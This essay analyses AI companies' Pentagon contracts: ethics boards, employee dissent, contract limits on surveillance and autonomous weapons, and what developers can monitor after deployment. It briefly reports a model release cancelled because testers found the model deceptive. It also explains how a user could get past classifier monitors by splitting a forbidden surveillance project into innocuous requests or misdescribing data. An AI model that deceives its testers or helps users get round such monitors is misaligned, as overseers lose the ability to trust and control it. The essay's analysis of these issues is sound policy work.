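A mass resignation also works only once. Axon set up a new advisory council, but most of the people who had persuaded it not to use facial recognition had left. In December 2025 the Associated Press reported that police in Edmonton, Canada, were testing Axon body cameras that could recognise faces from a watch list. Technology and opinion may have changed in six years, but a board with a binding vote could have made Axon justify its change of position.

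Members of Axon's ethics board could see the company's plans and describe them to reporters because police technology is mostly unclassified. Outsiders reviewing intelligence work on a classified network would need clearances, and could break the law by explaining why they had resigned.

### Engineers inside Palantir

Palantir's Privacy and Civil Liberties team has never had much prospect of keeping the company out of government work, because its early customers included US intelligence agencies. The team works much closer to the product than Axon's board did. Its engineers help to design controls in the software, such as limits on which officials can see a record and logs of each user's searches. Unlike a statement of principles, a good access control can prevent abuses every day.

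These controls depend on the customer, however, because a government agency decides who can access its data and who reads the logs. If senior officials want a search that the team would consider abusive, the software may record it, but an inspector would have to check the logs to find it.

Palantir also has an outside council of privacy advisers, which it set up in 2012. The council can discuss difficult cases with the company, but Palantir makes the decisions.

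Staff at Palantir have stopped at least one project. Andy Greenberg and Ryan Mac reported in *Forbes* in 2013 that engineers could use a hotline, known as the Batphone, to complain anonymously to the company's directors about a customer's work. After one call in 2012, Palantir backed out of a project to analyse public Facebook pages. Its chief executive, Alex Karp, also told the reporters that Palantir turned away as much as 20% of its possible revenue for ethical reasons. That figure is hard to check, and his example was a tobacco company. Neither case involved the defence and intelligence agencies on which Palantir had built its business.

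The team has also had to explain that business to other employees. When staff questioned Palantir's work for US immigration authorities in January 2026, the team's director referred them to an internal page about the work, according to *WIRED*. A team that works on a contract every day will understand it better than its critics do. The team will also find it awkward to recommend ending the contract, since its own work is part of the case for continuing.

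### Resigning and speaking out

Employees who have no vote can still resign. Caitlin Kalinowski, who led OpenAI's work on robotics and hardware, resigned in March 2026, about a week after the company announced its Pentagon agreement. She supported a role for AI in national security, but thought that surveillance of Americans without judicial oversight and lethal autonomy without human authorisation had deserved more deliberation. She said the company had rushed the announcement before defining the guardrails, and called this "a governance concern first and foremost".

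Kalinowski was complaining about the missing procedure. Even as a senior executive, Kalinowski could not make OpenAI wait. The company had already made its main concession, the added language on surveillance, so there was little left for the resignation to influence.

The best-known resignations of autumn 2026 were about AI safety in general. Jacob Coxon left Anthropic in September, warning that AI could cause human extinction and that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI was acting responsibly, according to the Center for AI Safety's newsletter. David Robinson, who had led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, had left by early October and called the company's culture "broken". OpenAI replied that it is strengthening its controls and slows down when it needs to.

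Coxon's warning drew much public attention to AI risk, and two months later Anthropic delayed its training. Dissent may have contributed to the delay, though Amodei did not give it as a reason. No defence contract changed after Coxon or Robinson left, and neither had made one the main issue.

Some employees objected without leaving. On 13 March a group from OpenAI and Google filed a brief in the D.C. Circuit, in their personal capacities, supporting Anthropic, a competitor, in its dispute with a customer that both their employers wanted to keep. Former judges, retired military officers and Catholic theologians also filed briefs on Anthropic's side. Anthropic lost in that court, but the employees' brief may have mattered inside the two companies, because executives could see from it that some of their staff would defend Anthropic's position in public. It gave those staff no say over their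 own companies' contracts, and Google signed its classified agreement six weeks later.

On 8 October 2026 Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, published an appeal to safety-minded staff entitled *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies*. The charge of ethics washing is one reason to agree with him. Another is that staff who leave can work for regulators or independent testers, who badly need their skills.

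The best argument for worried researchers to stay at OpenAI is the cancelled release of GPT-6.1 Astra. Someone had to design the tests, notice that the model was deceptive and persuade the company that this was serious enough to cancel the release. If the most worried researchers had all left in August, OpenAI might have tested the model less carefully or interpreted the results more generously. Outsiders could not have replaced them quickly, because they would have needed access to an unreleased model.

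Both arguments depend on whether the company acts on what its staff find, and that can vary by job. A researcher who tests new models at OpenAI has recent evidence that the work can stop a release, but an employee who stays in the hope of stopping a military contract has much less evidence that this is possible. That employee might do more good by training the military's version of the model to refuse some requests, or by asking for a written rule that large government contracts go to the safety committee before they are signed.

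## What the contracts allow a company to forbid

A safety committee reviewing a Pentagon contract would first have to work out what the wording forbids. Outsiders can attempt this only for OpenAI's agreement, among those covering classified networks. OpenAI has published several paragraphs of the deal it signed on 27 February 2026 and of the amendment it announced on 2 March, but not the rest. When The Intercept (2026) asked for specific contract language that March, a spokesperson sent links to Altman's earlier public statements.

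OpenAI describes three red lines for its Pentagon work: its technology may not be used to conduct mass domestic surveillance, direct autonomous weapons, or make high-stakes automated decisions, such as those in a "social credit" system. OpenAI states these prohibitions without conditions, but the published contract attaches conditions to them.

### A permission with conditions

The agreement lets the Pentagon use OpenAI's system "for all lawful purposes". It bars using the system to "independently direct autonomous weapons", but only where a "law, regulation, or Department policy" already requires human control.

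Under the condition about human control, the prohibition applies only to weapons that Congress or the Pentagon requires a person to control, so OpenAI has not added a limit of its own. The Pentagon already had to obey any such requirement before it signed, and the general permission applies to weapons without one.

The clause on high-stakes decisions likewise covers only decisions that already need a person's approval "under the same authorities". The agreement also bans use for domestic law enforcement, except where this is legal under the Posse Comitatus Act, which restricts the use of soldiers as police, and under other laws.

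A flat prohibition, like the two in Anthropic's policy for Pentagon work, raises mostly factual questions, such as whether a person approved a strike. Under OpenAI's wording, the parties must also settle the legal question of whether anything required that approval. The Pentagon's own lawyers will usually answer that question first, and a dispute about secret operations may never reach a judge. Washington Technology's *What rights do AI companies have in government contracts?* (2026) concluded that the published text gives OpenAI no "free-standing right" to prohibit an otherwise lawful use.

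Another question is whether the contract's limits change when the law does. OpenAI says the contract refers to the laws and policies on surveillance and autonomous weapons "as they exist today", so that a later change could not loosen its limits. *Can a Contract Freeze the Law on Autonomous Weapons?* (2026) cites 150 years of Supreme Court precedent to argue that "lawful purposes" instead refers to the law when the customer acts. Astral Codex Ten's *All Lawful Use* quotes OpenAI's national security lead as saying the company had intended the phrase to mean the law at signing, but the post doubts that the provision will work that way.

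The critics have the better argument about most of the published text, because nothing in the general permission ties it to February 2026. The exception is a sentence that requires rigorous testing of AI in autonomous and semi-autonomous systems under Pentagon Directive 3000.09, and cites the directive by its date, 25 January 2023. In *A Tale of Three Contracts*, the blogger thezvi saw a case that this sentence preserves the 2023 version, but doubted that the directive is much of a barrier in practice.

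### Purchased location records

Samir Jain of the Center for Democracy & Technology, an advocacy group, told Fortune (2026) that US law does not currently stop the government from using AI to analyse data it buys from brokers. For example, a Pentagon analyst might buy a year of phone location records for an American city and ask a model to list everyone who attended a series of protests.

The February wording would probably not have stopped the analyst either. It requires intelligence work involving "private information" to comply with the Fourth Amendment, two statutes, Pentagon directives and Executive Order 12333, which sets basic rules for U.S. intelligence agencies. It also forbids "unconstrained monitoring" of U.S. persons' private information, "as consistent with these authorities".

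A Pentagon lawyer could approve the search because records on open sale might not count as private information, a search with a defined purpose is arguably not unconstrained, and the listed authorities allow the purchase. SiliconANGLE (2026) reported that the phrase "private information" could allow the use of data bought from brokers. Field, in *How OpenAI caved to the Pentagon on AI surveillance*, objected that Altman had described the law incorrectly.

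Under that version, the Pentagon would decide whether the search could go ahead. The president could loosen the limit by amending the executive order, and the Pentagon could do so by amending its directives, without asking OpenAI. OpenAI says it could terminate the agreement if the government violates it, but on the Pentagon's reading there would be no violation.

The March amendment considerably improves OpenAI's position. It forbids "deliberate tracking, surveillance, or monitoring of U.S. persons or nationals", expressly including the purchase or use of commercially acquired personal data. On an ordinary reading, the analyst can no longer run the search, even though the law permits it. This is the clearest example in the published text of OpenAI obtaining more than existing law required. The limit also doesn't depend on a Pentagon directive, so a new directive would not obviously change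 it.

Brad Carson, a former general counsel of the US Army, welcomed the change, then imagined how an "evil" Pentagon lawyer might get round it. In comments that thezvi reproduces, Carson first considers the word "surveillance". The amendment cites FISA, the 1978 law on foreign intelligence surveillance, which uses the term for intercepting communications. The lawyer could therefore argue that analysing purchased records is not surveillance at all. "Tracking" and "monitoring" suggest following someone over time, so a single search for everyone near a certain street on a certain day might not count as either.

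The argument about "surveillance" is weak, because the amendment specifically mentions commercial data and courts are reluctant to read a contract so that some of its words have no effect. The argument about single searches is harder to dismiss, because a government could learn a great deal about a person from many separate searches, none of which looked like tracking.

The new language has other gaps. For individuals, the legal term "U.S. persons" covers citizens and permanent residents, so a foreign student in Chicago on a temporary visa may have no protection. "Deliberate" may leave out Americans whose records an analyst examines while looking for somebody else. The new language also opens with "Consistent with applicable laws", which a Pentagon lawyer could cite to argue that the parties meant only to restate the law.

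OpenAI says the Pentagon also affirmed that its intelligence agencies, such as the National Security Agency, would not use the service without a new agreement. Those agencies are among the most likely to want this kind of analysis. But the contract wording that OpenAI published does not include this restriction, and it would not stop another part of the Pentagon from running the search.

Under the amended agreement, Pentagon lawyers would still be the first to decide whether a search is allowed, since they would know about it and OpenAI might not. But if OpenAI found out, it could cite the agreement's wording and credibly threaten to terminate over a clear breach. thezvi thinks the wording also justifies OpenAI building safeguards based on its own interpretation of the ban.

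The amendment's history gives some reason for caution. Altman approached the Pentagon about it after a public backlash, and the parties had not formally signed the new language when Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported the change. thezvi, who relied partly on private sources, writes that the Pentagon offered to compromise on other points in its final talks with Anthropic but insisted on being able to analyse large amounts of third-party and public data about Americans. A few days later, the Pentagon accepted OpenAI's wording against using purchased data. It may have changed its mind to end a damaging row, or its lawyers may have thought the new wording would still let it do what it wanted.

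### A weapon that selects its own targets

Suppose a model on a military server analyses drone video, classifies some vehicles as missile launchers and sends armed drones to destroy them. An officer switched the system on, but nobody approves the individual attacks.

Directive 3000.09 defines a weapon as autonomous if, once activated, it can "select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator". This system as a whole seems to fit. But *Defining Autonomy*, a paper by Kateryna Bondar and Matt Mande of the Washington think tank CSIS, points out that people still apply the definition to the drone or missile and overlook the software directing it. Bondar and Mande want the Pentagon to count the software as a weapon too. Until it does, officials could class OpenAI's model as planning software and the drones as machines that attack the targets they receive, and might then conclude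 that the model was not directing an autonomous weapon.

Even if everyone agreed that the weapon was autonomous, the Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")* would not forbid it. The latest published version, from January 2023, requires a design that lets commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The weapon must also pass rigorous testing and, unless exempt, a review by senior officials. CSIS's *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread*, which discussed the previous version, noted that the phrase "human in the loop" never appears in Pentagon policy. A Pentagon official told reporters in 2023 that the new version "does not prohibit the development of any particular weapon system", according to Breaking Defense.

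In the summer of 2026, a Pentagon official told NOTUS that under the directive a human operator "has always been in the loop" (*The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate*). The directive does not require this, though the military may do it in practice.

OpenAI's prohibition applies only where a rule requires "human control", but the directive requires human judgment. An officer could exercise judgment by deciding to switch the weapon on over a particular area for an hour. If senior officials had approved the weapon on that basis, no Pentagon policy would require a person to control each attack, and OpenAI's contract would not forbid the use. The March amendment did not change the weapons clause, so this is true of both versions of the contract.

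The Pentagon would therefore decide whether the system was an autonomous weapon, whether it passed review, and whether any policy required human control. If OpenAI learned that the Pentagon had skipped the testing, it could object that the government had broken the agreement, but it would have no such claim if the Pentagon had tested and approved the weapon.

OpenAI's cloud-only restriction would not help in this example, because the model never needs to run on a drone. According to thezvi, Anthropic thought the restriction made no difference for much the same reason.

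A policy change could soon alter the weapons limit. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), signed on 5 June, gave the Secretary of War 90 days to update Directive 3000.09 and required annual reviews after that. The deadline passed in early September, and 谭 (2026) reported in *美俄被曝在联合国管控AI武器谈判中弱化安全条款*, a Xinhua article based on the *Washington Post*, that the government had still not published a new version late that month. None seems to have appeared since.

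Nobody outside the government can be sure whether the new directive will be looser. Michael Horowitz, who oversaw the 2023 revision, told NOTUS that the possible changes did not worry him much, because he trusts the military to want reliable weapons. But 谭 reports that at United Nations talks in September, American and Russian diplomats pushed to delete provisions that autonomous weapons should behave predictably and reliably, and that people should review targets identified by AI before an attack. Several of the deleted provisions resembled parts of the current directive.

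If the Pentagon removed a requirement for human control from its policy, OpenAI's prohibition would probably become narrower too, since the clause refers to "Department policy" without a date. The testing requirement might still apply in its current form, because it includes a date and OpenAI would have a decent argument that the 2023 standard still holds.

Congress could also make the limit stricter. A Senate committee approved rules on AI and autonomous weapons for the annual defence bill, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*. NOTUS reports that the bill would write some of the directive's testing rules into law and forbid the military to plan attacks with AI without "appropriate levels of human judgment". The bill does not define those levels. If it became law, "all lawful purposes" would cover less, and OpenAI would benefit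 from having a limit that changes with the law.

### The documents released in September

OpenAI's account of its agreement is hard to check against the 400-odd pages that The Intercept obtained and reported on in September 2026, because the most important passages are either disputed or blacked out.

The dispute concerns P00003, a version of the contract that expanded OpenAI's 2025 prototype agreement. A separate document that OpenAI and the government both signed on 6 February 2026 indicates that OpenAI agreed to P00003 that day. In the copy of P00003 that the government released, OpenAI's deliverables include testing and refining models with "minimal refusal rates".

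The Intercept had asked only for signed, final contracts, and none of the pages it received was marked as a draft. A Justice Department lawyer confirmed that this copy was the signed version, then withdrew the confirmation hours later, after The Intercept had contacted OpenAI. Days later, the lawyer said the document was not the final version and that the correct one would follow, but gave no date.

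OpenAI says it has "never agreed" to such language. The Pentagon's denial is narrower, covering only "any active" contract with OpenAI, and the parties signed a newer version on 27 February. The narrower wording may mean nothing, and a records office can easily release the wrong file. But Trevor Tiedeman, a special assistant to Under Secretary Michael, promised The Intercept an explanation of the mistake and then stopped replying. No corrected document seems to have come out since. The signed copy of P00003 would presumably settle the matter.

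The 27 February version has the same heading on testing and refining "OpenAI Mission Models", but the government blacked out all the text beneath it, so readers cannot tell whether the later agreement defines those models differently. If it did require OpenAI to supply models that rarely refuse, this would be hard to reconcile with the company's claim to "full discretion" over its safeguards.

That version also has a section called "System Oversight", which the government blacked out completely. The section might let OpenAI check how the Pentagon uses its models or let the Pentagon supervise OpenAI's system. The Intercept found no such section in the documents for Google or xAI, but the government had not yet handed over those companies' agreements for classified networks, so this is weak evidence that OpenAI got better terms.

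The contract paragraphs that OpenAI chose to publish leave out important terms. OpenAI says in its description of the deal that it has discretion over its safeguards, but the published paragraphs do not include the wording that grants it. They also omit how either side can terminate the contract, how much notice it must give, and who settles disagreements about what the limits mean.

### What the other companies accepted

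On 1 May 2026 the Pentagon announced agreements for its classified networks with SpaceX, OpenAI, Google, Nvidia, Reflection, Microsoft and Amazon Web Services. It later added Oracle as the eighth company. The Decoder's *Eight tech giants sign Pentagon deals to build an "AI-first fighting force"* reported that the announcement described the permitted purpose as "lawful operational use".

The Decoder presumed that the other seven had accepted the same terms as OpenAI, but nobody has published their contracts. OpenAI said its part was the agreement it had already announced. In SecurityWeek's *US Military Reaches Deals With 7 Tech Companies to Use Their AI*, an anonymous person familiar with one unnamed company's agreement said it calls for human oversight of missions in which AI acts autonomously or semi-autonomously, and for use consistent with constitutional rights and civil liberties.

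Those terms may be much weaker than Anthropic's, though they sound similar. A promise to respect constitutional rights would stop the purchase of location records only if the courts ruled the purchase unconstitutional. "Human oversight" could mean that a person approves each target, or only that a person watches a screen while the system attacks. Google's reported wording, that its models "should not be used" in such ways, may not bind the Pentagon.

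Under Anthropic's earlier terms, its two remaining bans applied regardless of what the law allowed. According to thezvi, the company's 2025 contract stated them explicitly and had no "all lawful use" clause. The system that hunts missile launchers would therefore have broken the ban on lethal autonomous warfare, even if senior officials had approved it under Directive 3000.09 or a new directive had allowed it.

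The search of location records is less clear-cut. Searching a whole city's records looks like mass surveillance, but the parties could have disagreed about how many people surveillance must cover to count as "mass". "Mass surveillance" has no standard meaning in American law, and the exact wording of Anthropic's contract is not public.

The failed talks between Anthropic and the Pentagon depended on similar details. Michael wanted the Pentagon to promise "appropriate human oversight" and to keep the ability to override or disable the system "as appropriate". Anthropic's lawyers thought "as appropriate" let the Pentagon avoid the commitment. A commander might decide, for instance, that an off switch was inappropriate because an enemy could use it. That might be a sensible military decision, but Anthropic would have had no say in it.

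In July, Senator Elizabeth Warren complained to the Pentagon that it had released "no meaningful information about contractual guardrails" for the May agreements (*Letter to DoD re AI contracts*, 2026). Companies may have negotiated better limits than the public knows about, or none at all. Employees and journalists cannot compare a company's promises with limits that are secret.

### What a company can do about a breach

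The Federal Acquisition Regulation, the main rulebook for federal purchasing, supplies standard contract clauses that favour the government. An agency can usually end a contract because it no longer wants the work. A contractor that thinks the agency has broken the contract must usually keep working while it pursues a claim, and with few exceptions cannot leave. OpenAI, however, says that, "as with any contract", it could terminate its contract if the government violated the terms.

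The 2025 agreements with the AI companies were "other transaction" agreements, which fall outside that rulebook, so the parties can write their own terms on data, disputes and termination. According to Lawfare, a company's rights then depend heavily on how the deal is structured, including whether the company contracts directly with the Pentagon or supplies its model through another contractor. A company that the Pentagon badly needs can negotiate a right to leave that an ordinary contractor would not have, but a company in a hurry may not get one, because fewer standard clauses apply by default. OpenAI began negotiating on a Wednesday and signed that Friday, according to thezvi.

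OpenAI may well have obtained a proper right to terminate. To use it, the company would have to learn about a forbidden use and show that the use broke the contract, probably with classified evidence. If it terminated and a court later disagreed, it could owe the government large damages. Vague wording increases that risk. A lawyer could advise terminating over a plain breach of a ban on purchased data, but would be far more nervous about doing so over a dispute about whether a search was "deliberate".

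OpenAI's contract with the Pentagon may be useful even where it only restates existing law. OpenAI generally could not sue the government for violating somebody else's rights under the Fourth Amendment, which protects people against unreasonable searches. But if the Pentagon has promised OpenAI that it will comply with the amendment, a violation may also be a breach of contract, and Washington Technology notes that this can change the remedies available.

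Money would be a poor remedy, though, because a company whose model helped with an illegal search may have lost nothing a court could easily value, and the people whose records the analyst searched are not parties to the contract.

Ending a contract also becomes harder once soldiers depend on the model. The Pentagon would want months to move to another supplier, as it did with Claude, and the disputed use could continue in the meantime. The company could insist on ending the contract immediately only if its terms allowed that, and doing so could disrupt operations unrelated to the dispute.

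Trump's June memorandum makes this kind of exit even less likely. It orders national security agencies to ensure, "through contractual clauses or other means", that no company can block, disable or degrade an AI system that the military depends on. It also directs them to end contracts, as far as the law permits, with companies that repeatedly act against this policy. Agencies may grant exceptions of up to a year.

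The memorandum does not change existing contracts. It also forbids "unauthorized or unlawful surveillance", so it does not require suppliers to help break the law. But an official could treat a supplier's repeated threats to withdraw over its red lines as grounds for ending its contract. The Pentagon also has a strong reason to seek tighter terms whenever a company wants to renew.

### Whether OpenAI's terms protect more than a ban

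OpenAI claims that its agreement has more guardrails than any earlier one for classified work, including Anthropic's. The claim looks odd given the weapons clause, but OpenAI relies more on its safeguards than on the contract's wording. It says it runs these safeguards itself and can stop a model from crossing its red lines.

Jessica Tillipman (2026), a scholar of government procurement law at George Washington University, thinks OpenAI's control over the cloud service and the safeguards may restrict the Pentagon more in practice than the explicit bans Anthropic wanted, even though the wording of OpenAI's contract permits broad use. A company can enforce a ban only after it discovers a breach, but it may not need to discover one if the model refuses the task.

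Astral Codex Ten argues that the guarantees are unhelpful because existing law on domestic surveillance and autonomous weapons has wide loopholes and the Pentagon can change many of the rules itself. That criticism is right about the weapons clause, but it is less convincing about purchased data because the March amendment limits a practice the law allows.

The two views conflict most over whether OpenAI may make its models refuse lawful requests. According to thezvi, both sides in the Anthropic talks cared so much about the wording because they believed a company that accepted "all lawful use" could not deliberately build safeguards to block lawful and otherwise safe uses. thezvi does not vouch for this legal theory. If it is correct, OpenAI's safeguards can enforce only the limits already in the contract. OpenAI could then block the analyst's search of location records, because the amendment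 forbids it, but would have little basis for blocking a weapon the Pentagon had approved under its own directive.

If OpenAI really has full discretion, it could block both, and its agreement might protect its red lines better than a ban that nobody can enforce. Whether it has that discretion depends on a sentence in the contract, which OpenAI has described but not published. It could presumably release that sentence without revealing anything about military operations.

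## What a company can see and stop after deployment

OpenAI's discretion over its safeguards is useful only if the company can tell when someone is crossing a red line. A ban in a contract gives a company the right to object to a use, but the company can exercise that right only if it finds out about the use. To prevent the use, it must also be able to interrupt the model while the customer is working. Anthropic had the right to object but could not detect a banned use or interrupt the model.

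### Claude on the Pentagon's networks

In its order of 27 August 2026, the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California treated Anthropic's lack of control as undisputed. The company's limits on Pentagon work were only contractual. It had no direct view of how the Pentagon used Claude Gov, and it could not read the monitor's risk scores or use the monitor to change the model's behaviour.

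Trained refusals were therefore the only safeguard that could block a request after delivery. If Anthropic's researchers found a new way around a refusal, the Pentagon's copy would stay vulnerable until a new model replaced it.

These facts come largely from declarations by staff at Anthropic, which had a legal reason to stress how little access it had. But the government controls the networks and had a strong reason to contradict Anthropic. It also audited Anthropic's software for malicious or unintended intrusions, and did not claim to have found any. Outsiders cannot inspect a classified network, so an admission by the other side in a lawsuit is about the best confirmation they can get.

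In March, thezvi wrote, partly from private sources, that Claude Gov's classifiers could refuse requests and that Anthropic's engineers could monitor queries. The court's findings contradict both claims, although the engineers may have seen some queries while helping to install the system. OpenAI had said in February that other companies relied mainly on usage policies in national security work. For Anthropic, that now looks closer to the truth than thezvi's account, but Claude Gov did keep some of its trained behaviour.

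Anthropic's lack of access also weakens one of Amodei's arguments. He told CBS that, as far as the company knew, nobody in the field had run into its two remaining limits, but the company would have known only if someone had told it.

### What OpenAI could catch

OpenAI says running its model in the cloud, with its own classifiers, lets it "independently verify" that nobody crosses its red lines. Its cleared engineers and safety researchers are meant to provide further assurance.

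A classifier is best at catching plainly forbidden requests, such as one from an analyst who uploads a city's phone records and asks for the names of everyone at a protest. It could also detect a user who keeps rewording a request that the model has refused.

It does much worse when a use is forbidden because of facts outside the conversation. Amodei made this criticism in a memo to his staff, described in The Decoder's *Anthropic CEO attacks OpenAI's Pentagon deal as "safety theater"*. A model lacks information about whether a person will review its output, whether the data it is analysing comes from Americans or foreigners, and how the customer obtained the data. A user can often get past a refusal just by misdescribing the data. The technical criticism is sound, but Amodei was only guessing when he wrote that such safeguards were "maybe 20% real and 80% safety theater" in military applications.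 He was also not a neutral judge of a competitor's deal, and he apologised after the memo leaked (Fortune, 2026).

Suppose the analyst expects a direct request about protesters to fail, and splits the work into smaller requests. The analyst first asks for code that finds devices that were within a few streets of each other for an afternoon, which a supply officer might also ask for to track lorries. The analyst then asks where each device usually is at night, and finally asks the model to match a list of addresses to a list of names, which is ordinary office work. An analyst can combine innocuous requests much as AI can combine what Anthropic called "individually innocuous data". If the analyst did the last step in a spreadsheet or with another company's model, no supplier would see the whole project.

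OpenAI could make its classifiers stricter, or have them examine a user's requests over several weeks instead of one at a time, but either change would probably produce more false alarms. Suppose one request in 100,000 belongs to a forbidden project. If a classifier catches nine in ten of those and wrongly flags one in 1,000 of the others, staff will face about 110 false alarms for every correct one. They would need clearances to investigate, and would often have to ask the customer what the user was working on.

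An engineer at a military headquarters could catch things that the software misses, because the engineer may know where the data came from and whether an officer reads the output. The February contract document that The Intercept obtained allows OpenAI to place engineers in combatant commands, the headquarters that run US military operations. But a security clearance wouldn't give an engineer access to every secret project, because the Pentagon decides who needs to know about each one. OpenAI also hasn't explained what "in the loop" means for its safety researchers, who might review flagged requests every day or only take an occasional phone call.

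Keeping the model in the cloud makes it easier for OpenAI to update the safeguards and, if the contract allows, withdraw the service. It does less to keep the model out of weapons. The news site Hvylya, citing The Atlantic, reports that hours before OpenAI accepted the restriction, Anthropic rejected a similar one because it thought the boundary between the cloud and devices in the field was "less a wall and more of a gradient".

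Outsiders can check very little of OpenAI's design. They can read the paragraphs the company published, and The Intercept's document confirms that OpenAI agreed to supply engineers. They cannot check whether the classifiers are running on the classified network, who receives the alerts, or whether the Pentagon has to approve updates. The contract's blacked-out "System Oversight" section might cover some of these points.

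Some of what OpenAI described publicly was also still only planned. In early March, after the company had signed the agreement, its national security policy lead, Connie LaRossa, said the terms of the safeguards "are still being negotiated". The parties had set aside three months to settle questions including the technical safety mechanisms.

### How Microsoft found out

One of Microsoft's military customers broke the company's rules while using Microsoft's own servers, which gave Microsoft an advantage that Anthropic lacked. Microsoft still learned about the use from journalists.

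Microsoft's standard terms forbid customers from using its technology for mass surveillance of civilians. Early in 2025 the Associated Press reported that Israel's military was using Azure, Microsoft's cloud service, to compile, transcribe and translate phone calls and text messages gathered through mass surveillance. According to the AP report carried by SecurityWeek, internal Microsoft data linked several Azure subscriptions to Unit 8200, an Israeli military intelligence unit. Microsoft interviewed dozens of employees, examined documents and hired an outside firm. In May, Microsoft (2025) said it had found no evidence that its technology had harmed people in Gaza or that the Israeli defence ministry had broken its terms.

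On 6 August The Guardian, +972 Magazine and Local Call published a more detailed investigation, reporting that Unit 8200 was using Azure to store and process vast quantities of Palestinians' phone calls from Gaza and the West Bank (summarised in Human Rights Watch, 2025). Microsoft hired the law firm Covington & Burling to look again.

The lawyers studied Microsoft's own business records, including financial statements, internal documents, emails and messages. They did not open the stored files, because Microsoft had promised not to access customers' content in this type of investigation. The records supported parts of the journalists' account, showing that the ministry was using Azure storage in the Netherlands and Microsoft's AI services.

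On 25 September Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, told employees that the company had disabled specified subscriptions, including some cloud storage and AI services. In the message, *Update on ongoing Microsoft review*, he thanked The Guardian, whose sources had information that Microsoft "could not access" because of its privacy commitments.

Business records could therefore support a specific accusation, but they had not led Microsoft to the problem. The company said The Guardian's allegations were more precise than the earlier ones. There may also have been a problem inside the company. According to Globes' *Microsoft Israel chief leaves amid ethical controversy*, the head of the Israeli branch left after Microsoft's global management investigated the branch's work with the defence ministry.

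In its final account of the affair, *Summary of 2025 External Investigation and Follow Up*, Microsoft also promises to review how it manages employees' security clearances in certain countries. Microsoft did not describe a particular failure. But an employee who holds a clearance from the customer's government may be legally barred from telling their employer what the customer is doing, and OpenAI's cleared staff could be under the same restriction.

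Microsoft could switch the services off, but it did so seven weeks after The Guardian's report, and by then the unit appears to have moved the data. According to extracts from the newspaper's later reporting, published by the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre, the unit took the calls out of the Netherlands within days of the first report and planned to transfer them to Amazon Web Services. Neither the Israeli military nor Amazon responded to The Guardian's questions. Lawfare reports that Israeli military officials told local media the unit had expected Microsoft's decision and backed up its data beforehand.

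If those accounts are right, the unit lost a convenient service but kept its recordings. Even so, Microsoft enforced its terms, and its services no longer supported that work. The rest of the ministry remained a customer, and Human Rights Watch, Amnesty International and other groups urged the company to suspend any other business that contributed to abuses.

Microsoft has since introduced stricter checks before it signs national security contracts and a channel through which employees can anonymously report misuse. The reforms do not include reading customers' content. The company has evidently decided to rely on what it can learn before a sale and from its own staff. This is sensible, but it will not help much when a customer changes its plans without telling anyone at Microsoft.

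### The school in Minab

On 28 February 2026, the day the United States and Israel went to war with Iran, a strike on an elementary school in Minab killed at least 175 people, including scores of children, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). Amnesty International counted more than 150 dead, at least 120 of them children. Human rights groups and news organisations investigated and concluded that the missile was probably an American Tomahawk. US Central Command, which was running the American campaign, declined to comment on whether AI had played a role.

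Central Command was using Palantir's Maven Smart System to choose targets. The system uses Claude and other AI tools to suggest and rank targets and match weapons to them (The Next Web, *Anthropic’s CEO says he doesn’t know if Claude was used*, 2026). When Bloomberg asked Anthropic's CEO, Amodei, in June what part Claude had played in the school strike, he said he did not know. He explained that Anthropic had no access and said "we don't know exactly how these models were used".

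Amodei also said he thought the military had followed Anthropic's principle that a person makes the final decision. The Next Web fairly objected that he could not know this without knowing how the military had used the model. Amodei may have been relying on what he knew of the military's procedures, but he had no way to check whether officers had followed them that day.

Central Command struck 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, or one every 86 seconds on average. Many people presumably worked on the targets at once, so this average doesn't show how long anyone spent on each. But Hamza Chaudhry of the Future of Life Institute warned that AI could speed up targeting until human approval was little more than a "rubber stamp". Even if Anthropic could read every prompt, it would not know how carefully an officer had checked the answer.

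No public evidence shows that Claude helped select the school. If it did, Anthropic's safety researchers would need to know what went wrong to try to prevent the next model from repeating the mistake. The usage policy would not help them, because it banned lethal autonomous warfare but allowed a model to suggest targets that a person then approved. A supplier could therefore maintain its limits on use and still be unable to learn from such a mistake.

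In June the Pentagon still had not released its investigation, according to Amnesty International USA. The Senate Armed Services Committee had approved a defence bill that would limit Hegseth's travel money until he released it, but Anthropic has no comparable way to demand an answer.

### Contractors and downloaded models

Claude reached classified systems in late 2024 through a Palantir platform, according to Scientific American. A contractor that builds the product around the model can decide what data it receives and what happens to its answers, and those choices may determine whether a use crosses a red line.

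The contractors agree to Anthropic's usage policy, but Anthropic can't tell from that agreement whether a military user has followed the policy. It would have to ask the contractor, which may not know or may be forbidden to answer, and which has its own relationship with the Pentagon to protect.

Even asking how a customer used a model can cause trouble for a company. After US forces captured Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, an administration official claimed in Axios' *Pentagon threatens to cut off Anthropic in AI safeguards dispute* that an Anthropic executive had asked Palantir whether the operation had involved Claude, in a way that implied disapproval. Anthropic flatly denied this, saying it had discussed only routine technical matters with its partners.

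Michael had listed what was apparently the same episode among his reasons for considering Anthropic a risk, and he later told the court about it. The court found nothing to show whether the executive was worried about the operation's legality, its morality or Claude's ability to do the work. Nobody disputed that Amodei had since told the Pentagon that Anthropic had no objection. Even on the government's account, Anthropic had asked a question and done nothing to stop the use, and the Pentagon still counted the question against it.

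A contractor could run the safeguards instead. Amodei wrote in his memo that Palantir had offered Anthropic and OpenAI a classifier that would supposedly block certain uses. He thought Palantir saw this mainly as a way to placate unhappy employees. That may be unfair to Palantir, but a contractor has little incentive to block requests from the customer that pays it, and the model's developer might never learn how well the classifier worked.

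Downloadable models leave the developer with even less control. A customer that has copied an open-weight model onto its own machines can retrain it to refuse less and run it without contacting the developer. The licence may forbid some uses, but the developer cannot see a breach and has no service to withdraw. Microsoft acknowledged in its May 2025 statement that it cannot see how customers use its software on their own servers and devices, so its reviews of the Israeli ministry did not cover such use.

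Anthropic keeps some bargaining power when the Pentagon wants a better version of Claude, whereas a customer that uses open-weight models can download a newer model without negotiating with anyone.

Chipmakers are even further from the final use. According to The Intercept, The New York Times reported in August that machine-learning software running on Nvidia chips was guiding fully autonomous drones. A company that sells general-purpose chips may not know which model its customers run on them.

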